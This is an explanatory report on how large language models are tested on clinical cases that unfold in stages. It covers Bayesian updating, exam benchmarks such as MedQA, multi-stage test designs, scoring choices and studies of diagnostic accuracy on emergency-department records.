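# Can large language models reason through a patient case as it unfolds?

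## What does it take to reason through an unfolding case?

Clinical reasoning is how doctors and other clinicians work out what is wrong with a patient and decide what to do about it. It usually takes more than one sitting. The patient describes a complaint, the doctor asks questions and examines them, test results come back hours or days later, a treatment works or does not, and a return visit sometimes shows that the first diagnosis missed something. This course of care, from first complaint to follow-up, is the clinical pathway. Large language models ("models" from here on) are programs trained on text that answer in text, and the best of them now outscore doctors on medical licensing exam questions. Those questions give the whole case at once, so the scores don't show whether a model can also work through a case that arrives in pieces, which depends on what such a case demands.

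*Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), a National Academies report by a US expert committee on diagnostic error, describes diagnosis as a cycle. The clinician gathers information, interprets it alongside earlier information, and forms a working diagnosis, which may be a single condition or a differential diagnosis (a list of conditions that could explain the findings so far). If the information is not yet sufficient, the clinician repeats the cycle. Findings can arrive in different orders, and the list narrows or changes as they arrive.

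### One invented patient

A 61-year-old woman comes to an emergency department after two days of shortness of breath and a sharp pain in her right side when she breathes in. The staff must decide how urgent her case is, and the doctor must decide what to ask. She used to smoke, has a slight fever, and took a twelve-hour flight last week. The doctor must now list the possible causes, such as pneumonia, a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot stuck in the arteries of the lung), or perhaps a strained muscle, and estimate how likely each one is.

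Her left calf turns out to be swollen. Clots in the leg can travel to the lungs, so pulmonary embolism moves up the list of possible diagnoses. Before anyone knows whether she has one, her doctors must decide whether to order a CT scan of the lung arteries and whether to start a blood thinner while waiting for it. Pulmonary embolism is one of the committee's examples of a condition that can do serious harm if doctors recognize it late, so the threshold for testing or treating is low. More generally, clinicians can start treatment before they are certain of the diagnosis, once they have reduced the uncertainty enough to choose well.

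The scan shows no clot, but it does show an inflamed patch in the right lung, which fits pneumonia. The doctor revises the diagnosis, stops the blood thinner and starts an antibiotic. The doctor also has to decide whether to keep the patient overnight and whether her calf still needs an ultrasound. By Wednesday the fever has not come down. The antibiotic may need another day, it may be the wrong one, or the patient may not have pneumonia. The National Academies draw this as a loop from treatment back to information gathering, since a patient's response to a drug is also evidence about the diagnosis. The laboratory then reports that the bacteria in her sputum resist the drug, the doctor switches to another, and the patient goes home on Friday.

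Six weeks later she feels well, but a repeat X-ray shows the shadow in the same place, reopening a case that looked closed on Friday. The doctor can put the shadow down to slow healing or look for a tumour behind the pneumonia, which in a former smoker probably means another scan.

### Diagnosis and management

*Management Reasoning* (Cook, Durning and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes diagnosis from management, which is deciding what to do for the patient. Diagnosis is mostly classification. The clinician labels a pattern of symptoms, signs and test results, and others can usually establish whether the label is correct. Management involves negotiating a plan, watching how it goes and adjusting it, and several plans may be reasonable. The patient's wishes and practical constraints nearly always affect management but should not affect the diagnosis. Given enough information, a clinician can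 make a diagnosis at a single point in time, whereas management decisions are expected to change.

The woman either had a clot on Monday or did not, but whether she should have spent that night in hospital depends on whether she lives alone, how far away she lives and what she prefers. Two good doctors could disagree about it. The preprint of a trial with physicians, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, describes management reasoning as weighing risky courses of action against each other, often with no right answer.

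Ordering tests can count as either diagnosis or management. The National Academies treat a test as a way of gathering information towards a diagnosis, but *Management reasoning scripts*, a study of simulated consultations, counts further testing as management, along with treatment, follow-up visits and the use of limited resources. The distinction between diagnosis and management matters when grading a model. An answer key can mark "pneumonia" right or wrong, but for the night in hospital, the reference answer (the answer counted as correct) has to come from experts who agree on a range of acceptable plans, or from what one doctor happened to do, and the quality of the score depends on that choice.

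### How a model takes in a case

A model's general medical knowledge comes from training, but its information about a particular patient comes from its context, the text it processes each time it produces an answer. In a conversation, the context is normally the whole transcript, including the model's own earlier replies. When a model works as an agent, carrying out steps and using software tools by itself, the context also holds its plans, reflections and interpretations of tool results, as *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) notes. So if the model wrote "probable pulmonary embolism" on Monday, that phrase is still in its context on Wednesday, alongside the scan report that contradicts it. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested how useful those earlier replies are in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* They had four models, the most capable of them GPT-5.2, answer in real conversations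 about coding, mathematics, writing and similar subjects, with either the full history or a reduced one. Replacing every earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often did no harm, and mistakes in the full replies sometimes carried over into later answers. Deleting the history altogether made answers much worse. None of the conversations were medical, and the parts of a patient's case are more closely connected than those of most chats, but the results show why a model's earlier judgments can do harm if they stay in its context.

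### What good updating looks like

There is an exact standard for how far a new finding should move a judgment. It is Bayes' rule, which takes its simplest form in odds. The odds of a disease are its probability divided by the probability of its absence, so a 20% suspicion is 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. Each finding has a likelihood ratio, which Parikh, Parikh and colleagues (2009), in *Likelihood ratios*, define as the probability of that result in a patient with the disease divided by its probability in a person without it. Then:

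odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

To return to a probability, divide the odds by the odds plus one.

Suppose the doctor put the embolism at 20% before touching the calf, and suppose a swollen calf turns up in 30 of every 100 such patients with an embolism and in 5 of every 100 without. The likelihood ratio is 6. The odds go from 0.25 to 1.5, and the probability to 1.5 / 2.5, or 60%. Now the clear scan comes back, with a ratio of 0.1. The odds fall to 0.15 and the probability to 13%. (The figures are illustrative, not measured values for these two findings.) Multiplication gives the same product in any order, so the end point would be the same if the scan had come first:

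| Order of findings | Start | After the first | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swollen calf, then clear scan | 20% | 60% | 13% |
| Clear scan, then swollen calf | 20% | 2.4% | 13% |

Halfway through the case, a doctor whose estimate is 60% has good reason to start a blood thinner, while one whose estimate is 2.4% has none. The order of the findings can therefore properly change treatment at that point, but it should not change the final probability.

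Using one fixed ratio per finding requires the findings to be conditionally independent. According to a course text from the University of California, San Francisco, this means that among people who have the disease, knowing the result of one test does not help predict the result of the other, and the same is true among people who do not have it. A swollen calf and a tender calf fail this condition because one leg clot causes both, so multiplying their ratios would count much of the same evidence twice. Giving the second finding a smaller ratio that allows for the first corrects this. The order of the findings still does not affect a correct calculation, because the probability of disease given both is the same whichever comes first.

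If a model reaches different diagnoses when a tester shuffles the same findings, something other than the evidence is affecting its answer. A fair test shuffles only the order in which the model receives the findings and keeps their dates attached, because the order in which events happened to the patient is itself evidence. For example, a fever that starts after an antibiotic means something different from one that starts before it. When the model rereads Monday's assessment on Wednesday, it should give that assessment a likelihood ratio of 1 if the findings behind it are still in the context, because the assessment adds nothing to them. Treating it as additional evidence can lead to anchoring, which means staying closer to an earlier judgment than the new evidence warrants.

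How much a test result tells a doctor depends on how likely the disease already was, as a glaucoma example from Parikh and colleagues shows. About 2.5% of people over 40 in southern India have the most common form of glaucoma. A nerve fibre layer scan with a likelihood ratio of 20, which counts as strong evidence, raises a 45-year-old's probability to only about 38% if the doctor knows nothing else. If the doctor has already found a confirmed high eye pressure (ratio 6.25) and a suspicious optic disc (ratio 20), the same scan raises it to 98.7%. The strength of a result matters as well. *Using likelihood ratios to analyze a series of tests*, a teaching page from the University of Nebraska Medical Center, gives a ratio of 4.2 for coronary disease when a treadmill heart tracing changes by 1 to 2 millimetres, and 39 when it changes by 2.5 millimetres or more, so a note that records both as "positive"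 loses most of that information.

Few clinicians do these calculations at the bedside, and the inputs are often uncertain. Parikh and colleagues acknowledge that the starting probability is an estimate and that the ratios have wide margins of error. The rule is most useful for checking the direction and rough size of a change in judgment. For example, a clear scan should greatly lower a 60% suspicion, and a judgment that barely changes is wrong whatever the exact ratio.

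### Three abilities

Bayes' rule covers only part of the work, because it takes the findings as given and produces only a probability. Somebody also had to feel the calf, order the scan and stop the blood thinner. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond MedQA* that at a first encounter the doctor may have neither history nor test results, and must ask for them while avoiding pointless questions and tests. Working through a case therefore takes three abilities: seeking information, revising a judgment and acting on it.

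A model can have some of these abilities without the others. It might request the right scan and then explain away the result, or revise the diagnosis to pneumonia and fail to stop the blood thinner. It might also never request the scan because it settled on a strained muscle before it had enough evidence, an error doctors call premature closure. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two abilities as a repeating cycle, in which the reasoner proposes explanations, works out what each one predicts, and uses the accumulating evidence to pick the most probable.

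### Exam questions and how close models are to the ceiling

Most of what people know about models in medicine comes from single-vignette questions, which describe a case in full and ask one thing about it. The standard collection is MedQA, which draws its English questions from the US medical licensing exam. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025), a survey of medical leaderboards, counts 12,723 of them. They typically describe a patient and offer a choice of diagnoses or treatments. The invented woman's case would fit into a paragraph giving her breathlessness, fever, the flight, the calf, and a scan with an inflamed patch but no clot, followed by four options including pneumonia. The author of such a question has already decided what to ask the patient and which tests to order, and has left out most of the irrelevant details.

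The best models score near the maximum on the MedQA exam. Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, tested 28 model configurations on all 1,273 questions of the English test set in October 2026. GPT-6.1 Sol got 96.9% right, Gemini 3.8 Flash 96.8% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 95.1%, each on a low reasoning setting. The usual figure for human experts is 87%, and the pass mark is 60%. Top scores have changed little since January 2025, when *MedXpertQA* (2025) listed OpenAI's o1 at 96.0%. Flawed questions probably account for some of the remaining gap. A physician who reviewed samples for *Medmarks* (2026) found MedQA items that nobody can answer as written, including one that depends on a missing heart tracing.

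Models have more room to improve on other exams. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested models from six developers in September 2026. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the best model scored 83.8%, compared with 90% for human experts. When the answer choices were removed, the average score of twelve models across MedQA, MedMCQA and a third set written for exam preparation fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Some of that drop may reflect questions that have more than one defensible answer without the options, but every model lost at least about 24 points, and a doctor with a new patient has no options to choose from. Familiarity with the questions contributes less to the scores than the answer choices do. Shown only the answer choices, the strongest models could reconstruct about a quarter of the hidden questions. Models scored 7.4 points higher on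 questions they could reconstruct, but most of their correct answers were to questions they could not reconstruct.

One specialist exam comes closer to an unfolding case. In *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, Guo, Du and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok-4 the 125 questions of a Chinese qualifying exam in prenatal ultrasound. The models scored 84% to 86% overall, against 89.6% for a chief physician. On 20 single vignettes they scored 60% to 70%, against the chief physician's 95%. On 47 questions from linked sets, in which the clinical information develops from one question to the next, they scored 89% to 96%, about level with the chief physician and contrary to the expectation that linked questions are harder. This is limited evidence that models can reason through an unfolding case, because Guo and colleagues submitted every question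 in a fresh session. No model had its previous answer in its context, or had to carry a judgment forward or take one back.

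## How does a multi-stage test differ from a single exam question?

A single-vignette question always presents one complete case and has one answer, which the tester checks against a key. A multi-stage test is any test that takes a model through two or more steps of one case. It has no standard design, and could be, for example, a set of linked exam questions about one patient or a simulated consultation of fifty exchanges. Design choices alone can change a model's score on the same patients by tens of points, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing how the tester ran the case.

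### Who releases the information

In staged disclosure, the tester releases the information in fixed steps, for instance the history, then the examination, then the blood tests. This shows how a model interprets evidence as it accumulates. In on-request disclosure, the model sees only what it asks for, so it can also fail by not requesting the evidence it needs.

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, separated the effect of presenting a case in stages from the effect of asking the question early. They cut 1,035 exam and dermatology cases into pieces and presented each case in four ways: as the original text, as the pieces joined in one prompt, piece by piece with the question at the start and an instruction to wait for sufficient evidence, and piece by piece with the question at the end. On the 600 cases from MedQA, GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model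 from 2025, scored 95.5% on the original text and 95.0% on the joined pieces. It also scored 95.0% with the question at the end, so receiving the case in stages barely affected its score. With the question at the start, it often answered early, and only 76.5% of its first answers were right, compared with 94.8% of its final answers. The reported score for the same conversations would therefore differ by 18 points depending on which answers were counted. Med42-70B, an older medical model, scored 38.5% on first answers and 79.0% when the question came last.

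*Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 1,000 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, both with the complete file and with information they had to request. When they had to request it, the models started with one sentence giving the patient's age, sex and reason for coming. They could then question a simulated patient or request examinations and tests, for up to 50 turns, before committing to a diagnosis. All seven did worse this way, by 25 to 37 percentage points. GPT-6 Luna, the most accurate with complete files, fell from 83.9% to 47.4% and ranked third without them. GLM 5.3 Flash fell from 79.7% to 54.4%. The seven included lighter versions of recent models but no flagship such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

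The complete file is a generous baseline because it contains every test the original doctors ran, including some that nearly identify the disease. Doctors order a biopsy, for example, only after they suspect something. To see how much of the loss came from poor questioning, Ravenda and colleagues gave every model GLM's interviews without GLM's diagnosis. Llama 4 Scout diagnosed 48.0% of cases from these interviews, up from 23.6% with its own. GPT-6 Luna rose to 56.3%, about level with GLM itself. An on-request score therefore largely measures how well a model interviews. To test whether a model can interpret findings, a tester needs to disclose them in stages or supply another model's interviews.

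Some multi-stage tests present the answer options, rather than the clinical facts, over successive turns. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) reports that this format reduced 17 models' accuracy, and their tendency to reject wrong suggestions, by up to 30% on average and by 65% in some models. Such a test measures resistance to suggestion, so a model could do badly on it and still interpret a new scan correctly.

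### What the model carries from one step to the next

A model's earlier answers stay in its context unless the tester removes them. *Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases* (Cha, Zhao and Zong, 2026) put each question about a patient to the model in a separate conversation, so the model's diagnosis, right or wrong, could not affect its answer about treatment. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the PrIME-LLM score, kept the whole case in context, including the model's earlier replies. A mistake at the first step therefore remained in context at the last, as it would if a hospital let a model follow a patient through the week.

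The tester can also correct the model between steps. Suppose that on Monday a model puts the invented woman's breathlessness down to an embolism. Before asking about treatment, the tester can either leave that mistake in the model's context or replace it with "pneumonia". Correction lets the tester judge each step separately, but it can raise scores by stopping errors from spreading and giving the model a conclusion it might not have reached. Exam writers do something similar when a later question names the diagnosis that an earlier one asked for. A physician who read the 189 cases for Cha and colleagues found 156 in which later questions referred back to the context or decisions of earlier ones.

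### Where the cases come from and who plays the patient

Xiao and colleagues sort medical tests by the background information they give the model. "Precise" background comes from exams and textbooks, and nearly every fact in it is useful. "Rich" background typically comes from hospital records and includes redundant and irrelevant material. When the background is "incomplete", the model has to ask for the rest. They expect tests to get harder as the background and question format become more like clinical practice, but most medical datasets still combine precise background with multiple-choice questions.

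The source of the cases also determines which kinds of patients a model is tested on. Exam questions tend to cover common, typical conditions with an agreed answer. Published case reports describe real patients, often with a diagnosis confirmed by biopsy or another definitive test, but journals choose them for their teaching value, and many are rare or atypical. A model's 54% on such cases may well understate how it would do with ordinary patients, who are found in hospital and practice records. *ClinicalMC* (2026) uses records in which a patient's condition changes several times during treatment, and sets the model a task at each key decision. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) builds its consultations from real general practice encounters.

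Turning an exam item into an unfolding case means rewriting it, which can lose information. When Fang and colleagues joined the pieces of their cases back together, models scored on average less than one point lower than on the original text, so cutting up the text did little harm. *MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) converted 1,387 exam and journal cases into 24-field records, which resident physicians corrected, and tested fifteen models both on the complete record and in a consultation about the same patient. Accuracy was 13 to 39 points lower in the consultation, with GPT-4o falling from 67.5% to 31.6%. Without the scores on the complete record, a low consultation score could reflect either hard cases or poor interviewing.

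Hiring people to play thousands of patients is expensive, so in most on-request tests, including the earlier AgentClinic, a second model plays the patient from a script. The score depends partly on how much this simulated patient volunteers. Ravenda and colleagues told theirs to answer only the question asked, briefly and in lay language, because a talkative patient would reveal most of the script in reply to "tell me what's wrong". That would reward models that ask little. Mohamed and colleagues tried three models as the patient and found that the doctor model's accuracy stayed within 2 points. When they kept the clinical facts fixed and varied only how the patient spoke, accuracy differed more, by 7 to 8 points between the least and most educated patients.

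Several teams have checked whether simulated patients behave plausibly. Two senior physicians read 32 of the consultations in *GPAgentBench-2K* and judged the patient's replies believable and highly consistent with the source records. Evaluators of *VeriSim* (2026), which adds communication problems to the patient's speech, rated its realism 4.05 out of 5. These checks do not show that a model will do as well with real people. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, had 1,298 UK adults work through medical scenarios, most with a model's help, and then repeated the experiment with a model in place of each person. Results were better and less varied with simulated users than with people, and the two sets of results correlated only weakly. Scores from simulated consultations therefore probably overstate how well a model would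 do with the public.

### What counts as a right answer

Testers can score the final diagnosis, every intermediate answer, the questions the model asked, or the case as a whole, and they can be strict or lenient about each. Ravenda and colleagues use a lenient rule, accepting a diagnosis in the right disease category even if it lacks details in the reference answer, such as a tumour subtype or a particular organism. Rao and colleagues use a strict rule for questions with several correct options, giving credit only if the model includes all of them and no wrong one.

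*Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that scores the steps a model takes to reach a decision. The model has a clinical guideline and questions a simulated patient one item at a time. The test compares its sequence of questions with the one the guideline prescribes, so a model could reach the right decision by asking sensible questions in another order and still lose marks.

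These choices combine differently in each test:

| Test | Cases | Who releases the information | Model's own earlier answers in context? | What the testers score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cha and colleagues | 189 from the Chinese licensing exam | Tester, with each question | No | Each question and the whole case |
| Rao and colleagues | 29 teaching cases | Tester, in steps | Yes | Each answer, all or nothing |
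| Fang and colleagues | 1,035, mostly exam items | Tester, in steps | Yes | First and final answers |
| Mohamed and colleagues | 1,387 from exams and a journal | Model asks a simulated patient | Yes | Final diagnosis |
| Ravenda and colleagues | 1,000 from a journal | Model asks a simulated patient and requests tests | Yes | Final diagnosis, lenient |

### ASCENT: exam questions rebuilt as a medical record

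In *ASCENT*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) turned single-vignette questions into staged ones. They started from 1,238 MedQA questions and divided each into the sections of a medical record: chief complaint, present illness, physical examination, laboratory results, imaging, and other results such as heart tracings and biopsies. For every section after the chief complaint, the reference answer gives an impression (the conditions or body systems a doctor should suspect so far) and a reason for it. If a new finding is not decisive, the earlier impression stands.

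Four physicians annotated 680 of the questions, working from drafts by a small model. For the other 558, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the drafts, and a physician and a medical student revised them. Of the resulting 3,078 steps, Choi and colleagues set aside 305, from roughly 124 patients, for testing and used the rest for training.

At each step the model sees all findings so far, together with the reference impressions and reasons for the earlier steps, and names what it now suspects. This is staged disclosure with correction. The score, called F1, combines precision (the share of the model's suggestions that match the reference answer) with recall (the share of the reference answer that the model named):

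F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It runs from 0 to 1. The models came from 2024 and 2025, so all are well behind those of December 2026. These are the results when the model gave only its impression:

| Model | First step | Second step | Third step onwards | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
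| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.49 |

Choi and colleagues conclude that even models with excellent MedQA scores have much room to improve when they reason in steps. But choosing one of four options and matching a physician's list of suspicions are different tasks, so a score of 0.72 on one cannot be compared directly with 95% on the other. Choi and colleagues also did not measure how physicians score on the same steps.

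GPT-5.2 scored well below o3-mini, a smaller and older model. Choi and colleagues attribute this to o3-mini's specialization in reasoning, but GPT-5.2's lower precision may be a simpler explanation. GPT-5.2 named 65% of the reference conditions, close to o3-mini's 71%, but only 44% of its suggestions matched the reference answer, compared with 72% of o3-mini's. Much of the difference therefore came from suggestions that were missing from the reference answer or that the grader thought too specific or too broad. A doctor seeing a breathless patient for the first time might prefer GPT-5.2's longer list.

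Choi and colleagues then removed the correction in a second run, giving o3-mini its own earlier impressions instead of the reference ones. Its overall F1 fell from 0.72 to 0.10, and it recovered in none of the 275 cases in which it gave a wrong impression. They interpret this as errors spreading from step to step. Taken at face value, the result would mean that a model that does well with correction becomes almost useless without it.

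Two other results make that reading doubtful. The score at the first step also collapsed, from 0.66 to 0.14, although there is no earlier impression to get wrong at that point, so something else must have differed between the two runs. And when Choi and colleagues deliberately made the latest impression too broad, too specific or irrelevant in 75 cases, o3-mini's score dropped by at most 0.05. That was a milder disturbance because the older impressions were left intact, but such a small drop is hard to reconcile with a collapse of 0.62. The count of failed recoveries is also unclear. The 275 are out of 305, which is the number of steps in the test set, not patients, and a model can't recover from a mistake at a patient's last step. The second run is a reason to test models on their own earlier answers, but it is a poor estimate of how much those answers lower the score.

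### Scoring by question and by case

Cha and colleagues looked at the other end of the problem, how often a model gets an entire case right. They took every set of linked questions from the 2017 to 2021 Chinese National Medical Licensing Examination, and after removing a duplicate and cases without patient details had 189 cases with 473 questions. Each case describes a patient and then asks two to four questions, for example about the diagnosis and then the treatment. Question-level accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly. Case-level accuracy is the share of cases in which the model answered every question correctly. They ran the models in September 2025:

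| Model | Questions right | Cases fully right | Cases expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.9% | 79.9% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.6% | 76.2% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.8% | 71.4% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4o | 83.5% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

The last column comes from multiplying the accuracy of each step. If a model is right on 90% of steps, and a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another, it gets two steps in a row right in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and five in a row right in 0.9⁵ = 59%.

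| Accuracy on each step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 51% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 81% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 90% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 98% | 97% | 95% | 90% |

GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96.9% on MedQA. If it were that accurate at each of five independent steps, it would still make at least one mistake in about one case in seven.

The observed figures in Cha and colleagues' study are close to the expected ones, so compounding accounts for nearly all of the gap between questions and cases. It also accounts for the effect of model size, although Cha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at preserving their performance across a case. The smallest version of Qwen2.5, with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), got 74.4% of questions and 48.1% of cases right, a gap of 26 points. Multiplying out its 74.4% over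 cases of these lengths predicts about 48% of cases fully right. The version with 32 billion parameters had a gap of only 13.5 points because it answered more questions correctly, leaving fewer mistakes to compound.

The gap was wider in longer cases, as multiplication implies. With two questions per case, it ranged from 8 to 11 points. With three, it was about 10 points for DeepSeek-R1, 19 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 23.5 for GPT-4o. With four, it reached 29 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 57 for GPT-4o. However, only seven cases had four questions, so each case changes the case-level score by 14 points.

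Since every question went into a fresh conversation, these results don't show a model losing track of a case, as Cha and colleagues acknowledge. Case-level accuracy would be a poor way to detect that problem anyway. The share of cases fully right is the chance of getting the first step right, times the chance of getting the second right after a right first step, and so on. Once the model makes a mistake, the case has failed, so the model's later answers don't affect the score.

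For example, suppose a model answers each of two questions in a case correctly 90% of the time, and an error on the first doesn't affect the second. It gets 81% of cases fully right. Now suppose a wrong first answer lowers its accuracy on the second question to 30%. It still gets 81% of cases fully right, but its question-level accuracy drops from 90% to 87%. The gap between the two scores shrinks from 9 points to 6, although the model has become worse at handling a case. To find errors that spread, a tester has to compare the later answers with and without correction of the earlier ones.

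Case-level accuracy is useful for showing how often a patient would face at least one error. But it gives all errors equal weight, so a wrong follow-up interval fails a case just as a missed clot does.

### Weak points of multi-stage tests

Multi-stage tests share some of the known faults of single exam questions and add others. Many reuse public material, such as MedQA questions, the online MSD Manual cases used by Rao and colleagues, and the journal cases in *Hx2Dx*, which go back to 1992. A model that met a case during training may recognize it and know how it ends. Nananukul and Kejriwal found a 7.4-point advantage on questions a model could reconstruct, and it roughly doubled, to 14.5 points, when the model had to write its own answer, as most multi-stage tests require. Reconstruction is an imperfect sign of exposure, since a strong model can sometimes guess a question from distinctive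 options.

*Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) checked whether models had memorized published case reports by giving them the title and first sentence and asking for the second. A review of the closest attempts found no exact match, and the models could not reliably name the journals or authors. Word-for-word memorization is therefore unlikely, although a model could forget the wording and remember the diagnosis. In *ASCENT*, HuatuoGPT-o1-7B scored only 0.50 even though its training data included these MedQA questions, so having seen a question and its answer does not supply the intermediate impressions.

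Ravenda and colleagues argue that the interview format reduces the effect of a model having trained on the published cases, because the model never sees a case in full. If so, that training helps more when the model reads the complete file, and some of the 25 to 37 points lost in the interview could come from the model failing to recognize cases it trained on. Comparing cases published before and after the model's training ended, as they propose, would help to settle this, since the model cannot have trained on the later ones.

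Multi-stage cases take a lot of work to write and check, so tests often include few of them. A score of 80% on 29 cases has a margin of error of about 15 points, compared with 2.5 points on 1,000 cases. Rao and colleagues ran every case three times, which evens out the randomness in a model's replies but doesn't make up for a small or unusual selection of patients. Splitting cases into steps doesn't add patients either. The 305 test steps in *ASCENT* come from about 124 people, and a model tends to get steps about the same person right or wrong together.

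Written answers also need a grader, which is usually another model when there are thousands of answers. Mohamed and colleagues compared GPT-4o's grading with the majority vote of three resident physicians on 200 consultations and found agreement of 88% to 90%. Nananukul and Kejriwal also used a model as grader, and an independent expert agreed with 49 of 50 of its verdicts. The choice of grader matters more when the judgment is harder. On 313 impressions from *ASCENT*, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 gave the same grade 84% of the time, and the F1 score was 0.08 higher with GPT-5.2 as grader. That difference is about as large as the gap between o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, though a more generous grader would probably raise both models' scores.

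Grading errors can lower a model's score as well as raise it. A grader that wrongly marks one in ten correct answers and one in ten incorrect answers pulls all scores towards the middle and shrinks the difference between any two of them by a fifth. A model with several roles in a test may also favour itself. In *Hx2Dx*, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite plays the patient, looks up the test results, grades the diagnoses and is also one of the seven models tested as doctors. It came fourth both with complete files and in interviews, so there is no obvious sign that it favoured itself. Human grading has limits too. In Rao and colleagues' study, a single medical student marked each response.

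The reference answer may be only one of several acceptable ones. In *ASCENT*, a model that proposes chronic obstructive pulmonary disease when the reference answer is "respiratory disorder" loses the mark for being too specific, even if the patient turns out to have that disease. A similar problem arises in tests that replay real cases. If a model in *Hx2Dx* requests a reasonable investigation that the original doctors never ran, the only response is that the result is unavailable, and the request uses up one of the model's 50 turns.

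Choi and colleagues acknowledge that how specific an impression should be is partly a matter of opinion, and they have not yet measured how often their annotators would agree. Without that measurement, we can't tell whether o3-mini's 0.72 is close to or far below the score a second physician would get against the first physician's answers.

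## Does performance drop as new information arrives?

People who say that models get worse as a case unfolds may mean that a model's later answers are worse than its earlier ones, or that its answers are worse when it receives the case in steps than when it receives the same information all at once. For example, a model might name the right diagnosis in 40% of cases from the history alone, 60% once it has the blood tests, and 80% once it has the scans, but 90% when it reads the finished record in one go. Its accuracy would double over the course of the case, but receiving the case in steps would still leave it 10 points lower than receiving everything at once.

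Comparing a model's early and late answers shows the effect of new information only if the question stays the same. If the tester first asks what kind of disease the patient has and later asks for the genetic subtype, the score can fall even as the model's assessment of the patient improves. Comparing a case given in steps with the same case given all at once is fair only if the model ends up with the same facts both ways. It usually doesn't in tests where it has to request information, because it receives only what it requests.

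### Abdominal pain in 2024 and 2026

Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, replayed the records of 2,400 patients who came to a Boston emergency department with acute abdominal pain. Each had appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the wall of the bowel). The records came from MIMIC-IV, a public database of de-identified hospital data. Its terms barred the researchers from sending records to outside services such as OpenAI's, so they tested open models they could run themselves, all built on Meta's Llama 2 from 2023. Each model started with the history of the present illness and requested examinations, laboratory tests and scans until it was ready to diagnose. In a separate run, it received all the information at once.

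| Model | Everything at once | Model requests the information |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 58.8% | 45.5% |
| OASST | 67.8% | 54.9% |
| WizardLM | 65.1% | 53.9% |

Each model scored 11 to 13 points lower when it had to request the information. Even with the complete files, the models did much worse than doctors. On a subset of 80 of these files, German residents averaged 87.5% and a more senior US doctor scored 92.5%.

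When Hager and colleagues then varied the amount of information, the models typically did best with the history and one kind of examination, and adding the rest made them worse. Llama 2 Chat diagnosed pancreatitis 21.6 percentage points more often from the laboratory results alone than from the full file, and cholecystitis 18.5 percentage points more often from the radiology reports alone. Doctors could not use this in a hospital, because they would already have to suspect the right disease to pick the one helpful test.

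The order of the information also affected diagnostic accuracy. Hager and colleagues always put the history first and tried every order of physical examination, laboratory tests and scans. By Bayes' rule, the same findings should lead to the same diagnosis in any order. But Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis varied by 18.0 points between its best and worst orders. The largest differences for OASST and WizardLM were 7.9 and 5.4 points, both on cholecystitis. No order was best for every disease, so a hospital could not have fixed the problem by always using the same one.

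Another of their experiments suggests why extra results lowered accuracy. They showed the models single laboratory values next to the normal range and asked whether each was low, normal or high. Llama 2 Chat recognized 26.5% of the low values and 50.1% of the high ones. Additional results are mostly noise to a model that cannot tell which ones are abnormal, and accuracy generally improved when the researchers deleted the normal results.

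Models have improved a great deal on these cases since then. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Hager co-authored, repeated the test in which the model receives everything at once. Four light or mid-sized models from 2026 (Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 35B) scored between 86.7% and 90.4%, about the same as the doctors in 2024, though the doctors read only 80 of the files. Even Qwen3.5 2B, with about 2 billion parameters, scored 82.0%, well above every 70-billion-parameter model in the original study.

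Schwethelm and colleagues also built a larger on-request test from the same database, with 10,000 admissions and 19 conditions, including pneumonia, pulmonary embolism and heart attack. The four larger models scored 82% to 88% on it. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 88.7% when given all the information at once and 87.9% when it had to request it. Qwen3.5 2B fell from 82.0% to 51.3%.

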